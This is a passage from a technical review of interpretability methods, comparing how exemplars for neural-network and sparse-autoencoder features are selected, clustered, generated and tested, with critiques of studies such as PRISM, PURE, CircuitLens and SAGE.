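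In one network, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation and average relevance of the neurons in one channel. For a single strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.55. They also show a channel of the image classifier VGG-16 whose top images by activation are brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. Its top classes by relevance are alligators, limousines and crocodiles, and the network seems to use the channel mainly for grey colours and scaly textures. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for the top alligator image, but only the 27th most relevant for an ambulance, its top image by activation.

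One argument against ranking images by activation is that it can return edge cases. A channel covers many positions in an image, so researchers can rank images by either the sum or the maximum of its activation or relevance across those positions. For one VGG-16 channel, maximum activation gave mostly the legs of long-haired dogs, while the other three rankings gave sea scenes. For another, summed activation gave round orange shapes, while the other three gave bow ties and neckties. Across the network, choosing sum or maximum changed the relevance-based sets less than the activation-based ones.

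This is good evidence that top activations can be unrepresentative of how a network uses a feature. It is weaker evidence that relevance finds the right examples, because two versions of relevance could agree and both be misleading. The user study in the same paper compared the full method with heat maps of important pixels, so it did not test the two rankings against each other.

Relevance also measures something different from activation. Another channel responds most strongly to thin white lines, including spider webs and whiskers, but its most relevant images mostly contain written characters, such as watermarks. "White lettering" may describe well what the network mainly uses the channel for, but it would poorly predict which images activate it. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets. Ranking by relevance requires a backward pass for each image as well as the usual forward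 pass, and it does not remove repetition, because two identical images get identical relevance. Relevance could replace activation in any of the formulas above.

### Too little variety and too much

A selection rule can't pick varied examples if the search pool doesn't contain them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably leave out the condition, and the description will still get a perfect score. In an informal check using search patterns written from the descriptions, about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

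Achtibat and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained on bird photographs. The top images for a feature often showed a single species, whose members shared so many traits that it was hard to tell which one the feature responded to. When they added ImageNet photographs to the search pool, the top images included other objects with the same trait. Of the two features they examined, one then appeared to detect red spots and the other small dots.

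But they also warn that too much variety can hide the common concept. The most relevant images for one VGG-16 channel showed such different objects that the connection was hard to see. The researchers then computed relevance separately for the three classes that used the channel most (strawberries, ambulances and hens) and showed the top images for each. The shared element was red, which appeared in the berries, the stripes on the ambulances and the fleshy parts of the hens' heads. For another channel, the classes were thimbles, chain mail and limpkins (speckled wading birds), and the shared element was a regular pattern of dots. These are the researchers' own interpretations of the images, but the results suggest that a varied set may be easier to understand when similar examples appear together.

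## What is gained by sorting examples into groups before explaining them?

Achtibat and colleagues saw that the color red linked one channel's images only after they looked at the strawberries, ambulances and hens separately. A program can do this sorting for any feature by collecting many exemplars, clustering them into groups of similar items, and passing each group to an explainer separately.

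Most of this work concerns polysemantic neurons. Much of the field has moved on to other units, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, but clustering keeps the neuron as the unit of analysis and sorts its examples into groups. Researchers also cluster examples for SAE features, some of which still have several facets.

### Why one mixed set can force a vague description

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier whose top 100 images include apples and sports scenes. Explainers usually have to name one property that all the images share, and here they have no good answer. "Apples" is too narrow, and "colourful objects and outdoor scenes" covers many images that would not activate the neuron. "Apples or sports" would be accurate, but it names two properties. Sorting the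 apples and the sports scenes into separate groups first makes each group easy to describe.

Grouping can also keep rare behaviours from being overlooked. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) found a neuron in GPT-2 Small with two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other. A random set of 20 exemplars would miss the rare behaviour about two-thirds of the time. A set of 100 would miss it only 14% of the time, but would typically contain about two examples of it, which an explainer could easily dismiss as noise among the other 98. Clustering can put those two in their own group with its own description.

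In principle, sorting examples into groups also limits the damage from copies. If 70 of 100 exemplars are copies of one notice, they should end up in the same group, and the explainer still gets the other 30 in other groups. Whether this happens depends on how the sorting program measures similarity and how many groups it makes.

### How PRISM works

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, use clustering to write five descriptions of each feature of a language model:

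1. They run 512-token excerpts from C4 through the model and average the feature's activation over each excerpt.
2. They take the top 1% of excerpts, divide them by rank into 1,000 equal slices, and keep one excerpt from each slice.
3. They compute an embedding of each of the 1,000 excerpts with a model that represents the meaning of sentences.
4. An algorithm called *k-means* sorts the excerpts into five groups. It starts with five centre points, assigns each excerpt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats until the groups settle.
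5. From each group they take the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, put brackets around the most active tokens, and ask Gemini 1.5 Pro for one description.

The slices in step 2 protect against copies better than top-k selection does. In a corpus of ten million excerpts, each slice would hold 100. A hundred identical copies would rank together, so they could fill at most two of the 1,000 places. But near-copies with slightly different activations could spread over more slices. Step 5 also uses top-k selection again, so any repetition left in a group can still dominate the examples given to the explainer.

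OpenAI had listed one neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but its PRISM descriptions include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

### Does PRISM describe features better?

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and ran them through the model along with 1,000 control texts. The AUC (also called AUROC) measures how reliably the fitting texts activate the feature more strongly than the control texts do. They tested 60 features per model (59 for GPT-2 Small) and compared PRISM's descriptions with existing ones. The existing descriptions came from Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL, and for the other models from Output-Centric, a method that also uses the feature's effect on the model's output.

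| Features | Best of five PRISM descriptions | Mean of the five | Single description from another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The large improvement in the first row is inflated because it compares the best of five descriptions with a single description. In one control, Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions taken at random from other neurons. The mean score was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five averaged 0.65, about the same as the single description written for that neuron.

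The real descriptions reached 0.85 on the same best-of-five measure, so they contain information about the neurons. The results can't show how much of the gain over 0.64 comes from grouping and how much from having five tries. A fair comparison would have the same explainer write five descriptions from five random, unsorted sets and keep the best. The existing comparison also changed the explainer, since GPT-4 wrote the older descriptions in 2023.

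The mean has the opposite problem. It suggests that a typical PRISM description is about as accurate as a single description, but five accurate descriptions of different facets would cover more of the feature than one. The AUC does not measure this coverage. It tests only whether texts that fit a description activate the feature, so a description of one facet out of five can get a perfect score.

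PRISM has no clear advantage on SAE features. On Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, even its best description scored slightly below Output-Centric, although the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.45 to 0.62 for PRISM, 0.49 to 0.67 for Output-Centric). SAE features may have fewer facets to separate, which would fit with the five descriptions of a Gemma Scope feature being more alike than those for any other model. The test may also be poorly suited to sparse features, because its formula counts ties as failures and a sparse feature can easily have an activation of zero on both texts. This could help explain a mean as low as 0.43.

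Kopf and colleagues also varied where in the activation range the excerpts came from. On GPT-2 XL, excerpts from the top quarter gave the same scores as excerpts from the top 1%, at 0.85 for the best description and 0.65 for the mean. Excerpts from the lower three quarters gave 0.69 to 0.74 and 0.53 to 0.56, respectively. The explainer sees only the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, so it may have seen mostly excerpts from near the top in both the top-quarter and top-1% cases. The equal scores therefore don't establish that widening the range within the top quarter does not lower scores.

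### What should count as similar?

PRISM's embeddings reflect what a whole excerpt is about, but a feature may respond to only a few of the excerpt's tokens. For the SAE feature from an earlier section that activates on "forever", PRISM would probably put excerpts about love songs, software licences and football clubs in different groups, and the explainer might then describe three topics instead of one word.

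*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with images. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, found in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP embeddings put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups because the pictures look different, even though the neuron responds to the same thing in both.

Foote's solution is to compare only the information that the neuron uses. Let h be the list of numbers that the neuron receives at the token where it activates, and let w be its list of input weights. The *neuron embedding* is

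e = h ⊙ w

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Adding up the entries of e and applying the activation function gives the neuron's activation, so e is a breakdown of where that activation came from.

For example, suppose a neuron has weights (2, 2, 0) on three inputs, which indicate a deadline, an apology, and legal text, respectively.

| Text | h | e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadline in a legal notice | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
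| deadline in a homework assignment | (3, 0, −5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| apology in a legal letter | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |

Foote measures distance as one minus the cosine similarity and merges groups whose average distance is below 0.5. With the raw numbers h, the two legal texts are 0.26 apart and the two deadlines are 1.47 apart, so the legal texts form a group. With the neuron embeddings, the deadlines are 0 apart and the legal texts are 1 apart, so the deadlines form a group. Like the neuron's activation, this second grouping does not depend on whether a text is legal.

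Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 Small, using up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. To include more variety, these were the first 100 found rather than the strongest 100. Multiplying by the weights cut the typical distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. However, the distances before and after weighting come from different spaces, and nobody checked systematically whether the groups match the facets a person would see.

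PURE uses nearly the same quantity for image networks. For neuron k and each unit i in the layer below, it computes

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the unit's activation and the derivative is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with it. If the neuron simply adds up weighted inputs, the derivative is the weight and R is the same product as Foote's. Dreyer and colleagues compute these values for a neuron's 100 top images and cluster them with k-means. Bağcı and colleagues also cluster this product, and then use the groups to split the neuron into units whose activations add up to the original.

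O'Mahony and colleagues had clustered the activations of the whole layer, which can vary for reasons unrelated to the neuron. For instance, one neuron in the PURE study responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's other activations also depend on whether the picture contains a boat or an aeroplane. When Dreyer and colleagues measured the groups with CLIP, PURE's were more distinct than the activation-based ones. This is only moderately reassuring, because CLIP is the network that separated the windmills from the dogs' ears.

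In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) group examples using information from further back in the network. Their method, CircuitLens, works on *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that approximate a layer's computation with sparse features. For each of 100 examples, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. It then groups the examples by how similar their lists are, measured by the Jaccard index. An explainer sees only the few tokens that mattered in each example, describes each group, and combines the descriptions into one.

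Sorting examples into groups first can reveal patterns that the usual marking of activating words does not show. One Gemma 2 2B feature often activates on words such as "and", "our" and "in" in medical texts, and an explainer learns little from seeing those words marked. The lists of earlier features for one group of examples included features for arms and joints, while the lists for another group included features for dashes.

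Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens with a method that shows the explainer 15 strong examples from the same corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. Over the ten layers tested, CircuitLens averaged 0.60 on *clarity* and the other method 0.43. Clarity measures whether texts written from a description activate the feature. The methods scored almost the same on *purity*, 0.64 for CircuitLens and 0.62 for the other method. Purity measures whether the feature activates mainly on inputs that fit the description. CircuitLens hides irrelevant text as well as clustering examples, so clustering may not be responsible for the substantial gain in clarity.

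### Grouping explanations instead of examples

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order by explaining before grouping. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of a neuron from its strongest examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". The program then clusters these conditions by their embeddings and picks one from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each chosen condition up to five times, keeping the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

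Liu and colleagues' method found about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The version without rewriting used the same groups, so these figures show that feedback helps but don't measure the benefit of grouping. The comparison with single descriptions is made only through examples.

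Those examples are mixed. For one neuron, the older description was names of certain US university towns. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and the names of any populated places. These differ in how general they are rather than describing separate facets. For another neuron, one of the first explanations was about words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. NeuronScope also can't recover a facet that the first explanations missed, because it groups explanations.

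### Checks with people

A co-author of the PRISM paper examined six features without seeing Gemini's descriptions of them. For each feature, the co-author labeled the five groups of examples and rated how varied the feature was from 0 to 1. Kopf and colleagues report a high correlation between these ratings and their automatic score, the average similarity of the five descriptions. For a feature that responds to units of time, the co-author and Gemini gave very similar labels. For a more varied feature, both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but only the co-author mentioned encryption and only Gemini mentioned personal experiences. Six features and one rater involved in the research are too few to settle much, and the co-author saw only sorted examples, so the check can't show that sorting helped.

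O'Mahony and colleagues ran a slightly larger test with eight people, three of them experts. The researchers averaged the activations in each group to get a new direction, then collected the images furthest along it. In four questions, participants had to pick out the image that didn't belong among images for one direction, and they were right every time. They also agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time, and the only objection was from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

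These people evidently saw clear themes. However, the study does not report how well they would have done with the top images of the original neurons, and some of those neurons already have a single clear theme. Near-copies would also make the intruder test easier, because anything different stands out from four pictures of the same building.

### How many groups?

The methods differ in how they decide on the number of groups as well as in what they compare.

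| Method | What it compares | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | meaning of whole excerpts | always five |
| neuron embeddings | inputs multiplied by the neuron's weights | depends on a distance threshold |
| PURE | contributions from the layer below | fixed in advance, usually two |
| CircuitLens | lists of earlier features and attention heads | depends on how densely the examples cluster |
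| NeuronScope | conditions taken from written explanations | depends on how densely the conditions cluster |

K-means always returns the number of groups the user specifies. If a feature has one facet, asking for five groups splits it into five arbitrary parts. If it has more facets than groups, some facets end up in the same group. *PURE*, by Dreyer and colleagues, reports both problems in its appendix. Splitting the top images in two made them much more coherent for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, while some other neurons seemed to have three meanings and needed another group.

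The right number of groups also varies within a single model. CircuitLens found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in the first layer it tested and 4.5 in layer 7. Five groups would be about right for layer 7 but far too many for the first layer. Kopf and colleagues accept some unnecessary splits because similar descriptions of the groups then indicate that the feature has one meaning. This works if the explainer identifies what the groups share, as it did with the units of time. If it describes five topics instead, a feature with one meaning will look polysemantic.

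Using a threshold avoids fixing the number of groups in advance, but someone still has to choose the threshold. O'Mahony and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to underwater scenes. General scenes and scuba divers form separate groups at one threshold and merge at a higher one, and either result is reasonable. For a CircuitLens feature that responds mostly to colours, the usual setting produced one group for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, but left out white flowers and a grey mouse. A looser setting put them all in one group, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues found clearer.

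Discarding small groups can also remove rare facets of a feature. O'Mahony and colleagues drop any group with fewer than five images. When they grouped the top images for the apples and sports neuron, this rule removed three with a net-like pattern. Those images may have been noise, but the rule would have removed them even if they showed a real facet.

### When copies form their own group

Near-duplicates are closer together than any other examples, so a clustering program can easily group them as if they were a facet, especially if it looks for dense regions. CircuitLens can form a group from as few as three examples, and three copies of a passage would have nearly identical lists of contributing features. If the other examples of the same facet were less alike, the copies could form a group while the rest counted as outliers.

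Dreyer and colleagues saw a similar effect with images of the same class. For several neurons, many of the top images showed one class, such as lacewings (a kind of insect) or buckeyes. These images were so similar that they formed one group, and the rest formed the other. This happened with whole-layer activations and, for at least two neurons, with PURE's own measure. The images were not copies, which would presumably have a stronger effect.

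Comparing the groups with class labels would not catch the mistake. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) includes such a comparison in its measure of polysemanticity:

Q = 2 × I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l))

The class of each image patch is y, and its group is l. H measures how varied each of them is, and I measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Q is 1 when groups and classes match perfectly. If one group held only pictures of the Buenos Aires planetarium and another only pictures of mosques, Q would be 1, even if the neuron simply responded to the domes in both.

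The ten legal notices from earlier sections show how grouping can hide a feature's meaning. With three groups, k-means would probably put the seven settlement notices in one, the two estate notices in another and the planning notice in the third. An explainer that saw each group separately might write "class-action claims", "claims against estates" and "planning objections". All three descriptions are too narrow, and the explainer can't make the comparison across groups that could have revealed the deadlines. The descriptions also differ a lot, so PRISM's score would make the feature look more polysemantic, whereas repetition usually makes a feature look less so.

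Removing copies before clustering helps, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues delete duplicate sentences when preparing their corpus. But in this example, deduplication would leave three notices that could still form three groups. Combining the groups' descriptions afterwards, as CircuitLens does, might produce "legal claims and objections", because none of the three descriptions mentions a deadline. It would be safer to show the explainer one or two examples from every group before it writes the final description.

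## Can generated inputs reveal what the found examples miss?

Selecting or sorting exemplars cannot separate two things that always occur together in the search corpus, but writing new inputs can. For the feature from an earlier section that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", a researcher can write a sentence with "Tom" but no "Hello" and measure the activation.

This approach began with images, because a program can calculate how to change a picture so that it activates a feature more strongly.

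### Optimising images

*Activation maximisation* builds an image that activates a feature strongly. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats. It searches for the image x that maximises

a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is a penalty for looking unlike a photograph. Without the penalty, the result is usually a noisy pattern that resembles nothing in the real world.

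*Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends optimisation because it separates what causes an activation from what accompanies the cause in the data. If a feature responds to the sea, the photographs that activate it most may all contain boats, but optimisation favours a boat only if it raises the activation.

However, activation maximisation can also produce repetitive images. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites an earlier finding that different starting images usually led to the same final image. Ten runs could therefore produce ten nearly identical images, even for a feature that responds to several kinds of image.

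Nguyen and colleagues got around this by choosing the starting images. For a neuron that identifies one class of image, such as bell peppers, their method works as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of that class through the network and record the activations of a late layer.
2. Use those activations to place the images on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together.
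3. Sort the images on the map into ten groups with k-means.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each group, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten blurry averages.

For the bell pepper neuron, this produced a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. For a grocery store neuron, it produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. These results show much more variety than a single optimised image, but the starting points still come from found photographs, so a facet missing from them has no starting image, and a group of near-copies could take up one of the ten places.

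*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing. It describes each image a by a table Gₐ, called a *Gram matrix*, with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ cᵢ(x, y) × cⱼ(x, y)

Here cᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), and the sum runs over all positions. The table records which channels are active together but not where in the image. The *diversity term* is then

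D = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images and cos is the cosine similarity of their tables. The program maximises this term together with the activations, so it penalises images with similar textures.

For one neuron, ordinary optimisation produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. A more varied set of generated images included some without eyes and one whose edges curved the other way, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another varied set, apparently for the same polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe, showed cats, foxes and cars.

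### How much variety a feature allows

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain why a single optimised image can be misleading even for simple features. In the visual cortex, complex cells respond to stripes at a particular angle wherever the light and dark bands fall, while simple cells need the bands in a particular place. Activation maximisation produces a single patch of stripes for either type, so the image doesn't show this difference.

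Random starting points don't ensure that the generated inputs are diverse. In a realistic model of a complex cell, every position of the bands gives at least 80% of the maximum activation, but one position is slightly better than the rest. When Cadena and colleagues ran six optimisations together without rewarding diversity, four ended at that position.

To get more variety, they maximised

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ × min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

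where P is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images in the activations of the layer below. The last term uses only the distance between the two most similar images, because an average can be high even when a set contains copies. Take six patches of stripes, three of them identical and the other three shifted by half a cycle (180°). Their average difference is 108°, exactly the same as for six patches spaced evenly around the cycle. The smallest difference is 0° in the first set and 60° in the second. The term in *Feature Visualization* adds up all pairs, so in principle it has the weakness of an average.

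Cadena and colleagues then raised λ as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. For the 256 units they examined in a fairly early layer of the image classifier VGG-19, the smallest distance between images grew twofold to a hundredfold. Units in a copy of the network with random weights allowed far less variety, so training must have produced most of it.

This is good evidence that optimising from random starting points understates the variety of inputs that activate low-level units. The evidence against multifaceted visualisation is less direct. Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers of their network, while Cadena and colleagues found variety in the early layers of VGG-19. But the two studies used different networks, and a viewer could easily overlook a shift in a pattern of stripes.

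A diversity term also has a serious drawback because it rewards any difference that doesn't lower the activation. *Feature Visualization* reports that the term can make unrelated details such as eyes appear and vary images in unnatural ways. For a neuron that responds to balls, one might instead want footballs clearly separated from golf balls and tennis balls. Requiring 90% of the maximum activation does not remove irrelevant details, since they have little effect on the activation.

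Irrelevant details can be useful if they vary from image to image, because whatever stays the same is then more likely to be the trigger. They are misleading when the same detail recurs and an explainer mistakes it for a facet of the feature. Erasing the detail and measuring the activation again would usually show whether the feature responds to it.

### Writing passages that resemble the exemplars

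Text cannot be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can, so researchers usually ask a language model to write new passages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses such passages to measure a feature's *sensitivity*, meaning how reliably it activates on text similar to its exemplars.

Each feature's 15 excerpts came from a search of 2 million tokens of text and included ten tokens on either side of the active one. Ten were the strongest examples, and five were a random sample that favoured strong activations. GPT-4.1-mini received these excerpts with the active tokens marked and wrote ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini received no written description of the feature, so a bad description can't explain a low score. In early trials, adding machine-written descriptions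 made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features. They dropped features that had fewer than 15 examples or that stopped activating on more than a tenth of their excerpts when the excerpts were shortened. That left 2,061 features. Because of these filters, the results provide little evidence about rare features or features that depend on long contexts.

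Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability scores (0.24). Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features scored above 0.9 on interpretability but had a sensitivity of zero, meaning none of the ten new passages activated them.

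Ten passages are a small sample, but a feature that activates on a quarter of such passages would activate on none of the ten only about 6% of the time. More importantly, for three of the eight features, the passages may have failed because they opened with the text meant to activate the feature, and a language model's activations depend on the preceding text. Across all features, about 30% of the new passages had five or fewer tokens before the intended trigger. Most of these still activated the feature, but they failed more often than passages with a longer lead-in.

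Poor imitation does not seem to explain most of the failures. Annotators compared new passages with a feature's exemplars without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its exemplars, compared with 83% of 24 real passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

### Why a feature may not activate

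If people can't distinguish passages that activate a feature from passages that don't, the content they see in the exemplars is not enough to activate it. An explainer could describe that content accurately and still be wrong about what activates the feature.

One possible reason is that the SAE represents some of the relevant cases with another feature. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that stays inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead. Another possible reason is that the exemplars share a detail that both the annotators and GPT-4.1-mini missed, which is more likely when the exemplars are copies of each other. If a feature detects one memorised sentence about wedding designs, all 15 exemplars could be copies of it, and newly written sentences about wedding designs might not activate the feature.

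A third possibility is that other features narrowly outscore this one. In a *TopK* SAE, only the k features with the highest scores can be active at once. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such SAEs on paraphrases of texts that had activated each feature. Among features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. The number of features in the SAE made little difference. In one SAE, features that had scored just above the cutoff on the original text were inactive on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above the cutoff.

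Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that had more features active at once. The two studies used different models and mostly different kinds of SAE, but the disagreement may come more from the examples they started with. Tian and colleagues worked mainly from a feature's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the marginal ones that a larger k adds.

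Huang and colleagues also warn that sensitivity is "not a semantic oracle", because some features legitimately respond to details of wording that a paraphrase changes. For example, a feature for the word "forever" should not activate on "always".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feature that responds to particular words can easily be mistaken for one that represents a more abstract concept. The researchers started with features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, which is the usual evidence that a feature represents reasoning. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. This produced at least a small but statistically significant rise in activation for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

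For 248 of the features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. Judged by these counterexamples, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The search could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are in practice.

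### Agents that test rival descriptions

Tests like these can also be part of writing a description, instead of coming afterwards. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that does this with GPT-5. It reads a feature's ten strongest exemplars from Neuronpedia and proposes four descriptions, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. For each description it writes a test passage, measures the activation, and does one of four things:

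- accepts the description if the activation matches the prediction;
- rejects it after repeated failures;
- refines it if it was partly right;
- keeps it and tries a different passage if the result flatly contradicts it.

At the end, the agent combines the accepted descriptions into one, which can cover several facets.

Testing generated inputs corrects some descriptions that one-pass explainers make too broad. A one-pass explainer described one feature as English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". For another feature, about locks that coordinate programs running in parallel, the agent tested "He turned the lock on the door" and found that ordinary locks did not activate it.

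Han and colleagues compared the agent with one-pass descriptions from the same model and exemplars, using ten features from each of four layers in three language models. *Generative accuracy* is the share of new sentences, written from the description, that bring the feature to at least half of its top activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.30 for the one-pass descriptions and 0.59 for the agent's. *Predictive accuracy*, the simulation score on held-out text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

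A description that covers only one facet of a feature can get a perfect generative score, as with the test used for PRISM. The large generative gain therefore shows that the agent's descriptions include triggers that work, but they may not cover all of a feature's facets. Only the predictive test could reveal a missing facet, and only if the held-out text includes it.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a multi-agent framework that tests each description on 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched passages that should not. The framework revises the description up to four times and ranks all versions on seven measures. One feature's first description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions added that the text was informal French.

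A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Up to four revisions compete with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are at about that rate, and GPT-4o mini is below it. The case studies suggest that revision can help, but the win rates don't show that it usually does.

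### Near misses and narrow descriptions

*DAFI*, an agent by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, makes better use of passages that should not activate the feature. A language model writes some passages that fit the description and some near misses that fall just outside it. If A is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that do not, the score is

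S = 2AB / (A + B)

The score is high only if both shares are high. For the deadline feature, the two kinds of passage would expose different mistakes:

| Description | Passages that fit it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| deadlines for class-action claims | activate the feature | homework deadlines also activate it, so the description is too narrow |
| legal notices | many have no deadline and don't activate it, so the description is too broad | homework deadlines activate it, so the description is also too narrow |
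| deadlines | activate the feature | don't activate it |

If all the fitting passages for the first description activate the feature, but so do 70% of the near misses, then A = 1, B = 0.3 and S ≈ 0.46. Near misses are therefore well suited to catching the narrow descriptions that redundant exemplars encourage, which random non-activating passages would rarely catch.

DAFI scored 91.4% on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, and the agent by Han and colleagues scored 78.3%. Part of this lead probably comes from the choice of test, because DAFI uses the test score to revise its descriptions and the other agent does not optimize for it.

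Liu and colleagues also tried replacing corpus exemplars with single tokens. They placed each token in the model's vocabulary directly after the start-of-text marker and recorded which ones activated the feature. No token appears twice, so this evidence contains no duplicates. Descriptions based on it scored 72.7% before revision and 88.5% after, compared with 82.1% and 91.4% for descriptions that started from Neuronpedia's exemplars. The small final gap suggests that later testing can make up for much of the weakness of the initial evidence. But single tokens can't reveal a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't", unless the agent later adds that context.

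An agent can test only the inputs its language model generates. If the exemplars are all legal notices about deadlines, the model may write near misses that are also legal and never test homework deadlines. Using one model to write descriptions and another to write tests might help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) raises a separate concern, that agents may match published findings through memorisation or informed guessing. Measuring activations on new passages offers some protection, because a remembered answer still has to predict those activations.

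### Are generated inputs varied and natural?

The variety of generated text depends heavily on the instructions. Tian and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to match the diversity of the exemplars, "neither more diverse nor more uniform". This instruction is sensible for measuring sensitivity, but it carries any redundancy over into the new passages. Given ten legal notices, the model should write more legal notices, which would probably all activate the deadline feature. The feature's measured sensitivity would then be perfect, but the test would reveal nothing about the competition rules. *SAEExplainer* instead asks for sentences that vary in context, phrasing, subject and scenario, though all must fit a written description.

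Tian and colleagues measured repetition by looking for identical runs of tokens ending at the active token. Two generated passages for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two of its real exemplars. For runs of at least five tokens, the figures were 4.3% and 3.7%. Generated passages were slightly more repetitive than found ones, even though GPT-4.1-mini wrote all ten in one request, which gave more variety than separate requests. The check covers only exact wording, so it could easily miss repetition among ten passages on the same topic.

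Generated inputs also differ from natural data in ways that can affect activations. With images, a weak penalty for unnatural pictures lets the optimiser find patterns that never occur in photographs, while a strong one gives more realistic pictures but can bring back the accidental associations that optimisation was meant to avoid. With text, the short lead-ins in Tian and colleagues' passages are one artificial feature, and a lone token at the start of a text is a more extreme case.

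A compromise is to look for near misses in real text. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similarity to find sentences that are close to a feature's activating ones but don't activate it. It reports that these sentences expose faulty descriptions more effectively, and that existing descriptions tend to be too broad. The sentences are natural, but they can't show whether a feature responds to "Hello" or to "Tom" if the two words always appear together in the corpus.

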